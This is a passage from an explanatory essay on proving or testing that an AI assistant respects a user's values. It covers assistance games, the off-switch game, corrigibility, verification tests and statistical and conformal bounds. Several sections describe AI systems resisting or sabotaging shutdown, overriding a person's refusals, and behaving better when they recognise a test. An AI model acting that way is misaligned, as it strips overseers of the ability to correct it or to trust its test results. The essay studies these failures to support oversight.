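In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a similar problem in which the observer knows an AI's goal but not its beliefs. In one example, doctors want to predict which treatment a medical AI will choose for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of the AI's beliefs fit all the observations but lead to opposite choices. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision under every model that fits. In the medical example, this condition rules out neither treatment, but in other cases it can rule out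 a dangerous one. Likewise, the evidence about Ana might rule out an unapproved message to her brother under every plausible account of her, while leaving the evening calls undecided.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also gives up on finding the exact reward function. It looks for one that leads people to respond to others approximately as the true one would, and shows that even this is sometimes impossible. Such a reward function would be enough for an assistant that only had to predict Ana. The assistant might correctly predict that she will answer if it puts the client through. But she would answer under either explanation, so the prediction doesn't show whether the assistant should put him through.

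### When the answers change

So far, Ana's values have stayed the same while the company tried to infer them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked members of the public to imagine that two patients needed a kidney but only one kidney was available. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

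Each session had 60 such comparisons, and participants could take part in up to five sessions, typically about two days apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time to make the comparisons harder to remember. In the two easiest of these six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. The researchers analysed the 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

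On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when they found the choice difficult, weighed more features, or took longer to decide. These patterns suggest that the changes were not purely random.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the disagreement may come from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since two such models could differ even if the participant had not changed.

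The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures. Stable answers and stable models were found together in 147 participants, and 153 had neither. AI models trained to predict people's choices made more errors about the unstable group. The difference was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained on each person separately. A language model trained on everyone's answers together did worse overall, but its difference between the groups was only 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

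Part of this difference is unavoidable. If someone gives their less usual answer to a question one time in five, a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong that often, and no model can do better unless it can tell when the exceptions will occur. The study involved hypothetical patients and lasted at most about two weeks, so it can't show how often people's values change over years. But it shows that a company could ask Ana the same question twice in a week and get different answers.

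The company's response should depend on why her answer changed. Suppose it asks her each month whether she would accept a fund with one per cent invested in missiles. She accepts it in January, February and March, and rejects it in April and May. If the last two answers are noise, perhaps because she was distracted, the company should give all five equal weight, and the majority accepts the fund. Following her latest answer would make the assistant buy and sell as her mood changed. If she has changed her mind, only the last two answers represent her present values, and the assistant should not buy the fund. Averaging all five would then hold her to a view she has given up.

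The order of the answers helps a little. If Ana alternated between yes and no for a year, noise would be more likely than twelve changes of mind. But a lasting change could still have a cause that the company should ignore. She may have grown tired of the question and started giving whichever answer ended it fastest, or the assistant may have influenced her.

Keswani and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their data. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an AI should follow their earlier, more careful choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, tiredness changes the planner and a change of mind changes the reward, but either can produce the same choices.

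Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not reveal why people change their answers, and that researchers also need to collect reasons. If Ana says in May that she has read about where the missiles were used, the company has grounds to follow her new answer. If she says she was sick of being asked, it should go back to her earlier answers, and probably ask less often.

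## Proving that a system will defer to the person

If the company can't establish what Ana values, it could try to prove that when the assistant might be wrong about what she wants, it will let her decide. Suppose her aunt invites her to Sunday lunch, and her brother will be there. Ana's specification covers messages to her brother, but it has no rule about lunch. The assistant estimates that she would probably enjoy the lunch but might hate it. A proof that the assistant will ask her first doesn't require anyone to know whether she would enjoy it.

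This is the idea behind Stuart Russell's phrase "provably beneficial". Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, calls machines beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". He proposes three principles:

- The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
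- It learns about them from what people do.

An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. The two players, a person and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows her preferences, but the machine starts with only a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences she might have. It revises these probabilities as it observes her.

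The person can choose her actions to teach the machine, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In one of Russell's examples, a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51 cents. She takes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most at first, $1.02, but the machine would then make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she takes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, and the total is $51.

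### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, studied whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. Their machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the act or switches the machine off. Let U be the value of the act to her, where doing nothing is worth 0. She knows U, but the machine doesn't. The machine's options are worth:

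- Acting: E[U], the average of U, weighted by the machine's probabilities.
- Switching off: 0.
- Waiting: E[max(U, 0)], because she allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative.

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as U's average and at least 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

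Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.8 to the lunch being worth +10 to Ana, and 0.2 to its being worth −20:

Accept at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
Ask Ana: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The difference of 4 comes from avoiding a 0.2 chance of losing 20. The result doesn't depend on the assistant's estimates being right. If it were wrongly 99% sure that Ana would enjoy the lunch, it would still do best to ask. For a certificate, the company could therefore prove that the assistant will ask without proving that it understands Ana.

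But Ana may misread the invitation or answer in a hurry. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If Ana errs more often than that, an assistant that maximises expected value accepts the invitation without asking. The assistant's confidence now matters too. If it assigns probability 0.99 to +10 and 0.01 to −20, accepting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it asks only if Ana errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain about U has reason to wait for a person only if that person is perfectly rational.

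They consider this reasonable in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Unlike a fixed e, their own model of error also makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

The company could make the assistant ask more often by programming it to be less sure of Ana's preferences than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes a machine less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from.

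### What the theorem assumes

The theorem relies on several assumptions besides the person's rationality:

- The machine already aims to maximise her utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem.
- She has a utility function, so that every act has a value U.
- She knows everything relevant that the machine knows.
- The game lasts one round, and asking costs nothing.
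- An act she would have allowed is worth the same to her whether or not the machine asked.
- Nothing the machine does changes her preferences.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption about knowledge. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

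| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to say yes if she has version 2.0 and no otherwise, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better, at 1.75, if the AI runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other code. So the AI has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. If it could tell her everything it had observed, always asking would be optimal again. But partial remedies can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues give cases in which the AI asks less when the person is better informed or when it can send a few more messages. The assistant should at least tell Ana that her brother will be at the lunch.

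*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, examines games with repeated rounds and games in which questions annoy the person ("CIRL" is an older name for assistance games). Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, and the person orders the machine to shut off after its first proposal. The machine can infer that the proposal was bad, ignore the order, and propose something else in the next round. Freedman and Gleave fix this by also letting the person answer "wait", so that "shut off" means she wants none of the alternatives either. The problem of annoyance is harder to fix. If a question annoys Ana by 5 units, asking about the lunch is worth 3 and accepting without asking is worth 4, so the assistant doesn't ask.

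However, Ana may also care about being asked. For example, sending her brother a message without her approval can wrong her even if she would have approved it. If she felt the same about the lunch, and not being asked reduced the value of accepting by 8 units, accepting would be worth −4. Asking would then always be at least as good, however often she erred. The theorem omits this preference, and including it strengthens the case for asking if the assistant has learned that Ana has it.

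Assuming that Ana has a utility function causes trouble when she can't rank her options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that uncertainty about which utility function someone has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one. If the city job and the country job are on a par for Ana, an assistance game has no true U for the assistant to discover. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently the next time. An assistant that took these reversals for mistakes could conclude that Ana's answers about jobs were unreliable and stop asking, even though Chang thinks AI should hand such choices back to people.

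Recent theory keeps the last assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences vary from round to round but assumes the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Its guarantees therefore don't cover an assistant that wears down Ana's objection to arms shares.

### Neth's three objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, under certain conditions, looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers expected utility. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI may not meet those conditions and may fail to defer even if it does.

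One condition for proving that an AI will defer to a person is that the AI maximises expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Many people are cautious in this way and might want their assistants to be too.

Another assumption is that the AI is certain to update by conditionalisation. This means that after learning some evidence, its new probability for any claim equals its old probability for that claim given the evidence. Doing this exactly is NP-hard in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. A sophisticated AI might also recognise that its updating could go wrong. Neth shows that if it gives this any nonzero probability, it should refuse free information in some situations. This result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how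 common those situations are.

Neth's third objection is that the AI may not have perfect access to the person's preferences. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel, and considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always accurate. But Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

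Neth uses this example to separate deferring from learning. If 2% of answers are misleading, asking Alice and doing as she says is worth slightly less than 40. Asking her and then letting Rob decide is worth exactly 40, because he would book the hotel even if she said no. On these figures about 84% of her refusals would be accurate, but Rob would override them all because she loses only 5 on average from a hotel she dislikes and 45 from missing one she would like. Good's theorem still holds, since Rob loses nothing by listening, but Alice can't stop the booking.

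One reply is that Rob is right to book because this gives Alice more of what she wants on average, and Neth accepts that this reasoning looks fine if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because engineers wouldn't have to get a person's values right in advance. If answers can mislead, engineers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth concludes that "provably beneficial" AI faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but little can be proved from them.

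The third objection is the most serious for Ana, because it requires only that she sometimes give the wrong answer. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers to the same comparison at least 6% of the time on average. If each person had one true answer and sometimes gave the other at random, their error rate would be about 3%, which is more than enough for Rob to stop asking.

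It is also unclear how far any of this applies to current AI. Neth grants that nothing in the design of language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that researchers have rarely trained assistants with assistance games because planning under uncertainty about rewards is computationally very hard and the method needs an accurate model of how people respond. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

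### When the machine has finished learning

The assistant has a reason to ask only while it might learn something from Ana's answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this point into an objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*. A machine could observe people until it had learned all it could about their preferences, then act on what it had learned instead of deferring. At that point, an order to stop would give it no new information. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it finishes learning, because it could not learn or act while off.

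Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their theorem assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

An assistant that stops deferring to Ana may do her little harm if it is right about her values. But suppose it is built on the assumption that she answers clients' calls because she values work, apart from rare slips. After a thousand evenings of calls, its model gives a probability close to 1 that she wants them. When she tells it to stop putting them through, it treats the instruction as another slip, so learning has made its mistake harder to correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed similar scenarios in which errors in a machine's reward model removed its incentive to obey a shutdown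 command.

Scott Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a machine could become certain of something false only if its prior had ruled out the truth. If the prior excluded a person's true utility function but allowed one 0.1% different, she would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action, so unless the machine was sure that observing was harmless, it would propose observing and let the person refuse.

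Yudkowsky answered that the machine can stop asking before it is certain, once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, which he expects to be far from human values under any learning rule that people know how to write. Alexander thought the main question in the dispute was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

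A broad prior helps, as Russell says, but the machine also needs a model of how people's values lead to their choices. Skalse and Abate's results mean that a nearly correct model may not secure Ana 99.9% of what she values. Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule, though, is an unproven prediction. A company offering a certificate would have to show that its model of Ana was good enough, which is the problem it hoped to avoid by proving deference.

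### Putting deference first

Engineers can also build deference in directly, without relying on uncertainty to produce it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from five conditions that Nate Soares and others proposed in 2015 for a "corrigible" system, meaning one that accepts correction:

- It shuts down when asked.
- It doesn't try to prevent people from shutting it down.
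- It doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown.
- Any systems it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

Nayebi gives the system separate rewards for deferring, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He weights the reward for deferring so heavily that the others can't outweigh it. For example, if the assistant earned an extra 50 points for asking about the lunch, it would always ask, even if Ana's answers were no better than coin tosses. Nayebi's proof of deference therefore doesn't depend on her being rational. If the system learns these rewards imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

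Benavoli and colleagues also give a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the assumption that one small verified module works. Ana's company already has something similar in the code that filters her calendar. A few more lines of code could hold back every reply to an invitation until she approves it. An engineer could prove that this works without knowing what the assistant maximises, as long as the assistant has no other way to send a reply.

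### Whether deference is respect

In the off-switch game, "provably beneficial" means that the person's expected payoff is at least zero, which holds because the machine can always switch itself off. This payoff is an average over the preferences that the machine considers possible, so it doesn't guarantee that the person would accept each act. Rob meets this standard while overriding Alice's refusals. In the terms used earlier, the machine promotes her values but may violate them.

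A guarantee that the assistant will always defer is closer to respect, but Nayebi proves that a system can defer perfectly and still leave someone worse off, or ignore the off switch and still benefit her. If Ana answered wrongly 90% of the time, an assistant that always asked about the lunch would make her lose 2.8 units on average, so she would be better off if it did nothing. To prove that his system is beneficial, Nayebi also assumes that immediate shutdown does no harm on average and that the person is vigilant, meaning that she stops the system whenever stopping looks better on the information she has. The benefit therefore depends partly on how she behaves.

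Deference also allows things that respect would not. A deferential assistant, like an obedient one, follows the order Ana gives in anger at midnight. If she approves the lunch because nobody told her that her brother was coming, the assistant has still deferred. It can also defer without ever mentioning the invitation, since she then has nothing to approve or refuse.

Refusals are safer to rely on than approvals. If Ana says no to the lunch and the assistant does nothing, at worst she will probably miss a pleasant afternoon, whereas a mistaken yes could put her at a table with someone she can't bear to see. Obeying a refusal isn't always safe, as when the hospital needs an answer about her brother, but it usually keeps the assistant from doing something her values forbid. To rely on her approvals, the company would also need evidence that she understood what she was approving.

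Deference is easiest to justify when the question depends on Ana's own attitudes. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that knows everything a person knows never needs to ask that person. An AI might know everything Ana knows about the right dose of a medicine. It is much less likely to know everything she knows about whether she wants to see her brother, because she usually has evidence about her own feelings that the AI lacks.

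## Tests and statistical bounds

An assistant that asked Ana about everything would be tiresome, so the company will want it to make some decisions alone. The company could test whether the assistant decides as she would. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) describe such a test as a short set of questions that a person could put to any machine, like a driving test. They worked out when passing it would prove that the machine's behaviour fits the person's values.

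They represent the person's values by a reward function. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy could earn from situation s onwards, and let V(s) be what the machine's policy earns, both measured by the person's reward function. The machine is ε-value aligned if:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

ε is the most that the person can lose by leaving decisions to this machine instead of an ideal one. If ε is 0, the machine is exactly aligned. Its reward function can be quite different from hers, as long as she loses no more than ε from its behaviour.

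A test can pass a misaligned machine or fail an aligned one. Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that keeps the chance of each error below a chosen limit. A test proves alignment only if it has no chance of passing a misaligned machine.

### Why a consistent reward function is not enough

Ng and Russell had already described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, which Brown and colleagues call the policy's consistent reward set. The company could work out the best policy for Ana, find its consistent reward set, and check whether the assistant's reward function belongs to it. This check is too weak because the set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The set also includes functions at its edge that make Ana's best policy optimal but tie it with other policies that she would reject.

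Brown and colleagues therefore require every policy that is optimal for the machine to be optimal for the person too. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as free evenings and money. The requirement is then met if the machine's weights w satisfy a strict inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one:

w · (features after the best action − features after the worse action) > 0

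The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. Each inequality rules out one side of the space of possible weights, and the region that remains is called the aligned reward polytope. Because the inequalities are strict, the polytope excludes weights that produce ties, as well as the reward function that is zero everywhere.

### Two questions for Ana's assistant

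Suppose Ana cares about free evenings, with a weight of 2, and about money in hundreds of pounds, with a weight of 1. A free evening is then worth £200 to her. The company asks the assistant to choose between (3, 0), which is three free evenings and no money, and (1, 3), which is one free evening and £300. Ana would take the three evenings, which are worth 6 to her, over the other option, which is worth 5. If the assistant's weights are e for evenings and m for money, it agrees with her only if:

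3e > e + 3m, so e/m > 1.5

The company then offers (0, 5) or (2, 0). Ana would take the money, which is worth 5, over the evenings, which are worth 4. The assistant agrees only if:

5m > 2e, so e/m < 2.5

Dividing by m is valid because the two answers together imply that m is positive. An assistant that gives both answers values an evening at between £150 and £250. If these are the only choices it will ever make for Ana, the company has proved exact alignment without learning the assistant's weights.

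The assistant could still get a closer choice wrong. Ana values (5, 0) at 10 and (0, 9) at 9, so she would prefer the first. An assistant with a ratio of 1.6 passes the test but takes the money, because it values five evenings at only 8. Ana loses 1 unit, which is acceptable if ε is 1. If she wants exact alignment, the company has to ask about this choice too, which would raise the lower limit on the ratio to 1.8.

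Brown and colleagues prove that an exact test is possible with any of four kinds of question. The tester can ask for the machine's preferences, the weights themselves, the rewards of particular situations, or the machine's estimate of the total reward from each action in each situation. Two preference questions were enough for an exact test in a small simulated world where a robot must reach a goal without entering the water.

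Brown and colleagues conclude that no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the system's policy. For example, an assistant that chooses between two options by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row, and more trials make this chance smaller but never zero. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing informative situations to observe. The resulting tests passed every aligned robot, but they could also pass a misaligned one.

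They also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify alignment in infinitely many others. The tester must be able to build any environment and read the robot's complete policy in it. Suppose the best possible situation is worth 1 to Ana, the worst is worth 0, and an ordinary Tuesday is worth 0.6. In both environments, the robot can stay in its present situation or take a gamble between the best and the worst. When the present situation is the Tuesday, the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best situation in the first environment and a 65% chance in the second. A robot that refuses the first gamble and takes the second values the Tuesday at between 0.55 and 0.65. If it passes the same kind of test for every other situation, its reward function is close to Ana's everywhere. It is then ε-value aligned in every environment with the same situations and rewards, even if the available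 actions and their effects differ.

"Two" is a little misleading because each policy contains an answer for every situation, so with 1,000 situations the tester reads about 2,000 answers. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent to everything. Such a robot could pass by luck.

### What the test assumes

The test assumes that Ana's values are a weighted sum. This is reasonable for evenings and money, but not for her rule about her brother, which allows no trade-offs, or for options she can't rank.

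The test also assumes that the assistant is rational, meaning that it chooses whatever earns the most reward by its own weights, and that its answers show what it would really choose. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose the assistant also gives weight to the commission the company earns on investment funds. Neither question mentions commission, so the assistant could pass the test and then buy Ana the fund that pays the company most. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as necessary, and that robots can sometimes notice that their features don't explain a person's behaviour and ask what is missing. That would help if the assistant lacked a feature Ana cared about, but not if it had one she didn't know about.

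People usually can't state their weights, so the tester may have to infer them from preferences first. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues did this with artificial people whose reward functions were known. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test was 72% accurate, which is far too low for a certificate. The researchers left open many questions about the hardest case, in which the person can't state her values and the tester can't see inside the machine.

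Later work on robots has shown that the answer key can be hard to write. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), which discusses verification for robots that learn to navigate, cites research by Knox and others, who found major flaws in reward functions that people had designed for self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks. If the company gets Ana's weights wrong in the answer key, an assistant with the same wrong weights can pass the test.

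### Three thousand clean decisions

A statistical test doesn't require anyone to know Ana's weights or the assistant's. The company lets the assistant make n decisions, and Ana marks each one that violates her values. Suppose the decisions are independent and she finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

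(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean decisions, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which at 200 decisions a day is 73 violations a year. To lower the bound to one violation a year, the company would need 219,000 clean decisions, or three years of the assistant's work. If Ana found one violation among the 3,000, the bound would rise to about 0.16%.

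The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular assistant is acceptable. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures.

The bound also applies to the average over all kinds of decision. Ana most wants certainty about messages to her brother, but suppose only three of the 3,000 decisions were about them. For those messages n is 3, and solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound of 63%.

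Statistical bounds also depend on whether the decisions are independent. If the assistant has a fixed way of dealing with each client, 3,000 decisions about 30 clients are more like 30 trials than 3,000, and 30 trials without a violation cannot rule out a violation rate of almost 10%.

### Keeping the test separate from the choice

The company might test 20 versions of the assistant and release one that passes. If every version has a violation rate just above 0.1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing with no violations, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

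Seldonian algorithms avoid this by keeping some of the data for a final test. Philip Thomas and others proposed them in 2019 and named them after Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's novels. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes the approach as a shift from maximising performance to avoiding undesirable behaviour. The designer chooses a measure g that is above zero when a system is unacceptable, and a limit δ on the chance of ending up with such a system:

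Pr(g(the system returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For Ana, g could be the violation rate minus 0.001, and δ could be 0.05. A typical algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a promising system, then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the system. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company can keep the version it has. But if the company keeps trying new versions on the same test data, it is again choosing the luckiest of 20.

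The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad system, which is different from the chance that a returned system is bad. Suppose 99 of every 100 candidates are slightly too error-prone, and 5% of those pass. About five bad candidates then pass for every good one, so most released systems are bad even though the guarantee holds.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the method to language models. They train a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm, using people's separate judgments of which response in a pair is more helpful and which is more harmful. They then train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a limit, and test the model on separate data.

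With δ set at 10%, the algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials, which by the calculation above is only just enough to support a 10% limit. In another comparison, GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts from two models, one produced by the new method and one by an earlier method without a guarantee. It found the new method's response less harmful in 46% of cases and the earlier method's less harmful in 29%.

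The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so many responses that score as very safe could offset a few very harmful ones. A violation rate for Ana would avoid this, because a good decision can't cancel a bad one. The cost model may also be wrong about what people consider harmful. Großmann argues more generally that reward models and written principles only shift the alignment problem to the specification. A cost model trained on other people's comparisons, for example, would not include Ana's objection to writing to her brother.

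### Adjusting when the assistant acts

A Seldonian algorithm accepts or rejects a whole system, whereas conformal methods can adjust how cautious the system is. The original method, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of error. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues explain in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that it uses the least cautious setting at which the average loss in past cases, plus a safety margin, is within a tolerance α. The expected loss in the next case is then at most α, provided that the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely.

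Suppose the assistant attaches a confidence score to each decision. It acts alone if the score is at least λ and asks Ana otherwise. The loss is 1 if it acts alone and violates her values, and 0 in every other case. Raising λ can only turn actions into questions, so it never increases the loss. If the company has 999 past decisions and α is 1%, the safety margin amounts to one extra violation:

(violations + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01

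The company can therefore use the lowest λ that would have allowed no more than nine violations. The 1% is an average over many such calibrations, so the violation rate for a particular λ may be somewhat higher.

If the assistant makes too many mistakes, it will have to ask often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers the error rate among the cases in which a system does give an answer. If it would be wrong in a fraction μ of all cases, and the target is α, it has to decline at least this share:

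(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If the assistant would violate Ana's values in 5% of decisions and she accepts 1%, it has to refer at least 4% to her, or about eight a day. This minimum assumes that its scores identify the worst decisions perfectly, and with poorer scores it has to ask her more often. In Kotte's experiments, language models had an average confidence of 74 to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. At strict targets, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

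Prinster and colleagues extend conformal risk control to the choice of policy. Suppose the company has an old assistant with a good record and a new one that is more useful but untested. Their method limits how many times more likely the new assistant may be to take any action than the old one was. It uses the old assistant's record to estimate the risk at different limits, starting with the safest, and stops before the risk exceeds the tolerance. As the limit rises, the new assistant goes from behaving much like the old one to behaving almost as designed. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

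Any finite limit forbids the new assistant from taking an action that the old one never took. If the old assistant never wrote to Ana's brother without asking, the new one won't either. But the method also can't approve a new kind of help if the old assistant provides no evidence about it.

### Situations and verdicts

All of these methods need test cases like those that will arise later. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and that users may change how they phrase requests. Kotte tested the effect of changing the cases by calibrating systems on one dataset and using them on another where their error rate was above the target. The systems missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and a standard method of adjusting the threshold as errors came in didn't prevent this. A stricter monitor, which received feedback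 on every case, certified none of the 16.

Suppose 1% of next year's decisions for Ana are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, such as replies to the hospital. The company has no evidence about those decisions. All of them could be violations, so the limit on the overall rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 800 violations a year.

Even when the mix of cases stays the same, good results in easy cases can hide bad ones in hard cases. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that guarantees averaged over prompts have this problem, and notes that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions. The company could set separate bounds for mail, calendar and money, but it would need enough tests of each.

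The tests also need reliable verdicts. For many decisions only Ana can supply them, and at ten seconds each, 3,000 verdicts would take her more than eight hours. If she noticed only half of the violations, finding none in 3,000 decisions would support an upper limit of 0.2% on the violation rate instead of 0.1%. Her verdicts may also vary from day to day, like those of the people in the kidney study, so she would probably mark some decisions as violations even if the assistant were perfect.

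Researchers have looked for ways to use fewer human verdicts. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) describes a method that finds the same threshold as complete checking but skips verdicts that can't affect it. In one small example, it needs nine verdicts instead of seventeen. A language model can also act as the judge. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers statistical guarantees about how often such a judge agrees with people, but warns against treating them as "absolute correctness certificates". For Ana, the company would also have to show that the judge agrees with her in particular.

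### When a system can recognise a test

Unlike a parachute, an AI system might behave better in a test if something reveals that it is being tested. For instance, the company's test inbox might contain invented clients whose problems are suspiciously tidy.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this, using what he calls normative indistinguishability. Its assumptions are:

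- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The system's behaviour can depend on information that is correlated with being tested.
- There are two hypotheses about the system that predict the same behaviour in the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can show which hypothesis is true, because any given test record has the same probability under both. For example, one assistant might never write to Ana's brother without asking, while another refrains only when the inbox looks like a test. Three million clean test decisions would be no better than 3,000 at telling them apart.

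The last assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. Any finite test leaves some situations unobserved, whether or not the system can recognise the test, but random sampling normally deals with this. If the company draws its tests at random from the situations that arise in real use, and the assistant can't tell the difference, violations will be as common in the tests as in use. If the assistant can tell the difference, the statistical bound may no longer hold.

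Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much that ability can matter:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between the probability of some behaviour in tests and its probability in use. I is the amount of information, measured with natural logarithms, that the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used. If I is zero, the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

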